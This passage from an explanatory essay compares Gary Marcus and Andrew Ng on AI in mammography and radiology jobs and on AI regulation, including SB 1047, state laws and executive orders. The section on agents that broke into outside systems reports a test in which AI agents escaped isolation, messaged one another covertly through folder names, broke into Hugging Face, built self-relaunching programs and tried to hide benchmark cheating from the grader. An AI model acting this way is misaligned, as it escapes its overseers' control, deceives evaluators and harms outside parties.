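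The AI-supported group did at least as well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, a January 2026 paper in *The Lancet* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI (95% confidence interval 76.4 to 84.2) and 73.8% without it (68.9 to 78.3). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval for that ratio was 0.65 to 1.18, so the apparent reduction may be chance, but the trial ruled out the 20% increase that its designers had set as the limit.

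According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the system also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, so most mammograms must have had one reader instead of two. A radiologist still read every one, much as Marcus and Little had recommended. But software replaced many second readings without any loss of accuracy, a good example of the automation Ng expected.

Earlier software had also looked good in trials. American regulators approved a cruder form of computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of them. Works in Progress describes a study of 43 clinics in which those that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists guided by the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without it found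 68%. Many of those using the software seemed to assume that a film without a prompt showed no cancer.

MASAI is stronger evidence because it followed ordinary screening patients for two years, but doctors can defer too much to modern AI as well. Knowable Magazine cites a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI gave them wrong answers.

### Why there are more radiologists

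Hinton had said his forecast might take ten years instead of five. Those ten years have passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only of image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work alongside AI.

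In his 2022 Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which was aimed at Hinton rather than Ng, Marcus wrote that "not a single radiologist has been replaced". He pointed to outliers, images unlike anything in the training data, such as one with a speck of dirt that a human would recognize as a glitch. Two years later, in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he repeated the sentence about radiologists and added "Still true".

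The claim was true, but it is weak evidence of how well AI reads scans. American public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Under such rules, a hospital would still employ radiologists even if its software read scans perfectly. In *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, West (2025) gives these legal barriers as a central reason not to treat radiology as a guide to other professions.

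Demand has also grown. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Nobody lost a job, because faster scans led doctors to order more of them. Radiologists also do other work, and a 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The total included teaching, image-guided surgical procedures and meals, so the share is probably higher for a radiologist who mainly reads scans.

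Marcus also suspected that Hinton had done harm, noting in The Gradient that the forecast had frightened radiology departments and that many countries were short of radiologists. The United States shows little sign of lasting damage. Its radiology training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and remain among the most competitive in medicine.

The evidence on image reading itself has moved toward Ng and Hinton's view. A 2026 Knowable Magazine article describes AI that interprets some images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who worked on both CheXNet and MURA, explains in the article why that need not make radiologists redundant. If AI finds 95% of the nodules on a lung scan and a radiologist finds 90%, the radiologist will still find some of the 5% that the AI missed, because the two make different mistakes.

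In 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of CheXNet's lead developers, and Topol, who had criticized it in 2017, jointly proposed three ways to divide the work between AI and radiologists. Under the proposal, described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, AI could prepare a patient's records before the radiologist reads the scan, or draft the report afterwards. A hospital could also sort cases by difficulty and leave some of them entirely to AI.

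## Whether regulating AI protects the public or large companies

Marcus and Ng both fear that AI companies will end up writing the rules for AI. Ng thinks most AI law should regulate particular uses rather than the underlying technology, as the insurance rule that a physician must do the final read of a scan does. Marcus wants a public agency to review AI systems before companies release them widely.

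Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. A large company may welcome a strict rule because it can afford lawyers and audits that smaller rivals can't. An industry may also weaken or block a rule, leaving the public to bear the harm. Ng warns about strict rules that keep rivals out, while Marcus worries about both those and weak rules. The two men took opposite sides on a California bill, but neither appears to have answered the other's policy arguments directly.

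### Ng's case for regulating applications

In his December 2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng compared AI to the electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power an armed drone or run machinery in a bioweapons lab. He argued that just as governments should regulate weapons and medical devices rather than motors, they should regulate AI in medicine, lending and driving rather than the models that engineers train and test before anyone uses them. He objected to a White House order that used the amount of computation used in training to measure a model's risk.

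He did want some rules. He thought rules for applications should get stricter as the number of users grew, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100, and its owner can better afford to comply. He asked Congress to make companies with large audiences share information with agencies, academics and journalists. He also wanted more money for agencies such as NIST, the federal standards institute, to estimate the odds of specific disasters.

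Ng thought exaggerated fear was driving the demand for broader rules, and he listed who gained from that fear. Non-profits could raise funds, and individuals could earn speaking fees. Large companies that would rather not compete with open-source software could obtain licensing or reporting requirements that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He granted that some people voicing these fears were sincere.

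Ng repeated this argument in September 2026, when he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was again stoking them for publicity and to shape regulation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. But that month's warnings began when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Someone who quits in protest is unlikely to be promoting the company, and Constantin's outlet found that the posts that followed were imitation rather than a coordinated campaign.

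### Marcus's case for a public agency

In May 2023, Marcus told a Senate subcommittee that the United States needed a new federal agency that could review AI systems before release, monitor them in use and recall flawed ones. He based the idea on the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. If a company wants to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it", according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*.

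He gave details a month later in *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023). Before a large release, a company would have to submit a safety case, and outside experts could demand more data or further safeguards. Auditors would check the system again after release. Small research deployments would need little more than registration. Marcus also wanted licenses for generative AI and a law making companies liable for harms they cause indirectly.

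Licensing is one of the requirements that Ng says large companies want. In *Controlling AI* (2023), an article for *Communications of the ACM*, Marcus himself said he feared "governments making rules that entrench the incumbents, whilst doing too little for humanity". To prevent this, he proposed giving scientists, ethicists and civil-society groups a place in writing the rules, and having independent outsiders do the audits. When TechCrunch asked him whether everyone who understood the technology already worked for a company, he replied that there were 100,000 computer scientists with some relevant expertise. He admitted that recruiting enough auditors was "a real worry".

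The two plans overlap more than their slogans suggest. Both men would place stricter requirements on systems that reach more people, and both use 100 million users as their example. Ng's definition of an application includes a chatbot with that many users, so he agrees to regulate much of what Marcus wants to review.

Ng would let a company release a chatbot and then make it disclose what happens, while Marcus would make the company show before release that the benefits outweigh the risks. Disclosure may reveal a harm only after many people have suffered it. Prior approval can prevent the harm, but it also delays useful products and gives companies more reason to try to capture the agency, which could block their rivals' releases.

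### Extinction and catastrophe

Ng told the Senate forum that he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction. To show how an agency might estimate such a risk, he multiplied the chances of three steps over the next century. He put the chance that a leading AI system would go rogue and pick a goal that involved wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000. He put the chance that other leading systems would fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it would gain the means to kill everyone at less than 1 in 100:

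*1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000*

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, though he believed the risk was "vanishingly small". Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each is the chance of a step happening given that the earlier steps have happened. If companies train their systems in similar ways, the flaw that makes one go rogue may also affect the others, so they would be less likely to stop it. Raising each of the last two figures to 1 in 10 makes the result 1 in 100,000. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction, and a full estimate would add the others.

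Marcus isn't very worried about extinction either. In his September 2026 essay calling for a boycott of generative AI, he wrote that people are too widespread, diverse and resilient for machines to annihilate, and would fight back. But he thought catastrophe was a real risk, and named AI-made pathogens, wars started or worsened by disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He summed up his view as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high".

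Both men also think AI companies exploit talk of doom, but they attribute opposite aims to the companies. Ng thinks the companies want regulation. In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview promoting his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus said that doomsday talk seemed to him a way to distract people from harms the companies didn't know how to fix, such as discrimination and the use of artists' work without payment. He compared the companies to factories that dump chemicals in the water and leave society to clean up.

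Neither explanation shows whether the warnings are true, and almost everyone in the debate has something to gain. According to Joshua Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suspected "ulterior reasons" behind the warnings. But a slowdown in AI would hurt Nvidia's chip sales. Ng invests in AI companies, and Marcus had a book to sell.

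Ng has become somewhat more worried about catastrophes short of extinction. In 2023 he argued that AI advice would not make a bioweapon easy to build, just as ChatGPT's advice does not make it easy to win an Olympic medal. He expected AI that finds software flaws to help defenders most, since they can patch what it finds. But he thought a state might use it against a target with weaker tools, such as a regional bank. By June 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had become so good at finding flaws that Ng, in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, called the period before defenders catch up "a legitimate risk".

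In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) described a deluge of hacks that autumn, which some people called "Black October". He cited Anthropic's Jason Clinton, who expected the attacks to get much worse but thought the bad period might last only a year or two. If so, Ng would be right that defenders eventually win, but a year or two is still long enough for the attacks on infrastructure that Marcus fears.

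### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Most of its requirements would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Kohler and Klaus (2024) list its main duties in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. Developers would have had to publish and follow a written safety protocol, commission a yearly outside audit, and be able to shut down any model still in their control. They would also have had to take "reasonable care" not to cause or enable catastrophes such as a biological attack.

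In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), Ng urged Newsom to veto the bill. He wrote that the maker of a motor can't guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it, and that the bill put AI developers in the same impossible position. He argued that its vague requirements would force companies to hire "armies of lawyers", which developers of free, open software could least afford. He also wrote that some companies with proprietary models, which he did not name, had lobbied intensely for rules against their open competitors.

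Marcus had addressed similar arguments in an open letter to Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who also opposed the bill. He wrote that the bill required developers to put reasonable safeguards in place against a short list of extreme harms, not to predict every use of a model. He added that companies that can spend $100 million on training are "not exactly 'little-tech'", and that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the shutdown duty did not apply to open models that were no longer under their developer's control.

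Ng's analogy overstated what the bill demanded, because the bill required reasonable care, which is much less than a guarantee. Kohler and Klaus point out that American developers already owe the public reasonable care under ordinary injury law, so the bill mostly clarified an existing duty.

Ng's concern for open-weight models is harder to dismiss. Once a company publishes such a model, it can't monitor how people use it or take it back, so it would find it harder to meet a duty to prevent misuse than a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The $100 million threshold would have exempted a startup from the bill's duties. But a startup that relied on a free model from Meta would still have lost it if Meta had stopped publishing because of the liability. Supporters thought the amendments had largely solved this problem, but the bill was vetoed before that could be tested.

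### Why large developers fought the bill

Most large AI companies opposed SB 1047, which suggests that the bill did not favor them. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus wrote that most or all of the major technology companies had joined a lobbying group that fought it, and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had fought it continuously. Meta's Yann LeCun also opposed the bill, according to Fortune (2024), while Elon Musk supported it. Pillay and Booth (2024) reported on a letter of support from four professors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

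The opposition counts heavily against Ng's argument in this case, but doesn't refute it entirely. Meta published open-weight models, so it had the same reason as Ng to object. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Ng's theory predicts that kind of support, although Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill itself.

The lobbying fits Marcus's fear of weak rules better. Before the final vote on the bill, legislators dropped a planned state agency, the penalty of perjury for false safety statements, and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened. Marcus still wanted Newsom to sign it, because it protected whistleblowers and might make companies more careful, and because its defeat would suggest that "Big Tech always wins".

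Marcus agreed with the bill's critics on one point, that a "messy state-by-state patchwork" of laws could stifle AI. He thought Congress should therefore pass a national law, but he wanted California to go ahead in the meantime.

### Laws and orders since the veto

California and New York did go ahead with AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

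A company with that much revenue can afford to publish a safety plan, and startups don't have to, so the New York law is a poor way to shut out smaller competitors. It may be too weak to satisfy Marcus, though. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure, which Ng had recommended for companies with large audiences, rather than the prior approval Marcus wanted.

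President Trump planned to sign an order on May 21, 2026, setting up a voluntary review of frontier models, but postponed it. Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks reportedly opposed the order, and OpenAI reportedly supported it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). The order disclaimed any mandatory authority and "still couldn't survive a few last-minute calls", as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) put it in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. An order Trump issued in early June gave companies a 30-day window in which they could choose to submit their models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026).

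In his June letter, Ng called that order "a reasonable compromise" and thanked Sacks for helping to make it so. He compared excessive AI rules to the hundreds of hours of training that many states require before anyone may braid hair for money, and concluded that no regulation is often better than over-regulation. But according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks had played a key role in lobbying Trump against the May version. Businessmen who talk a president out of a rule for their own industry are also shaping regulation, but in the letter Ng warns only about lobbying for stricter rules.

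Ng soon had a better example of safety arguments that helped a large company. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, and restricted its use for building competing language models. Ng accused the company of using safety to hinder its rivals, though the restriction did not depend on any law.

Three days after the release, the US government barred non-citizens from using either model, citing national security. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it cut off everyone, and access to Fable 5 did not return until July 1, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Ng also opposed this restriction. The episode supports his worry about how governments use such power, but an agency with established procedures, as Marcus proposed, might have acted less abruptly.

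### Agents that broke into outside systems

The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's newsletter, describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI ran AI agents on a benchmark that required them to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they discovered that they could leave one another messages in the folder names of an internal service. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned one another work. About 700 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and built programs that relaunched themselves after deletion. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, and they kept going to learn how to hide the cheating from the grader. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered outside systems during tests.

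These events weaken the case for two of the numbers in Ng's extinction estimate. He had justified the 1 in 1,000 partly by saying that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law. The agents at Hugging Face recognized that the break-in was not allowed but continued. He had also assumed that other AI systems would probably raise the alarm, but hundreds of agents joined in, although all came from one company. The events don't make extinction likely, because the agents were trying to pass a test and had no means of killing anyone.

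The break-in is also a problem for Ng's distinction between technology and applications. The models were unreleased and still in testing, so they counted as technology under his 2023 definition, and a law that covered only applications would not have applied to them. Marcus's FDA-style review would not have covered them either, because it begins when a company wants to release a product widely. SB 1047's written safety protocols come closer to addressing the problem, because they would have applied to the developer.

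The Batch concluded that the solution was better software engineering and safety practices rather than a pause in AI development. The details support the call for better engineering, since OpenAI said that monitors of the agents' reasoning, which it had not used on these tests, would have flagged the break-in more than a day in advance. The Batch says practical defenses exist and developers "just have to use them". But a company under competitive pressure may not use them, and a law could require it to do so without requiring a pause.

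### Calls for limits and a pause

Some of the pressure for limits now comes from the developers. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block the release of a model that fails outside safety tests. The rule would cover only very large models from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue, according to the Ambient Advantage Briefing (2026). The proposal is close to what Marcus told the Senate in 2023, although Marcus named Amodei in 2024 as perhaps the "worst culprit" for doomsday talk.

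Ng's theory implies that the proposal is a bid for advantage. But the proposal would bind Anthropic and exempt startups, as well as any company that gives its models away and earns little from AI. Anthropic could still gain if it found the tests easier to pass than its large rivals did, so it matters who designs them. Marcus's demand for independent experts addresses that risk more directly than Ng's preference for fewer rules.

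By September, Marcus wanted to go further than Amodei. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade and written that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Marcus thought the estimate was too high but took the lack of a plan seriously. He called for a pause in building, or at least deploying, AI that people can't trust, and for a deal with China so that both countries would slow down. The pause would end once companies could show that their systems were reliable.

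Marcus proposed a public boycott because he had "lost faith" in the government, which he considered too close to the industry. A boycott doesn't rely on an agency that companies could capture, but it works only if many customers give up products they find useful. It also can't replace the rules he wants. On September 29, the day technology executives met Trump to discuss AI, Marcus again argued on television that self-regulation was "not enough" (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). His plan still depends on a government that can resist the companies, which he no longer believes the United States has.
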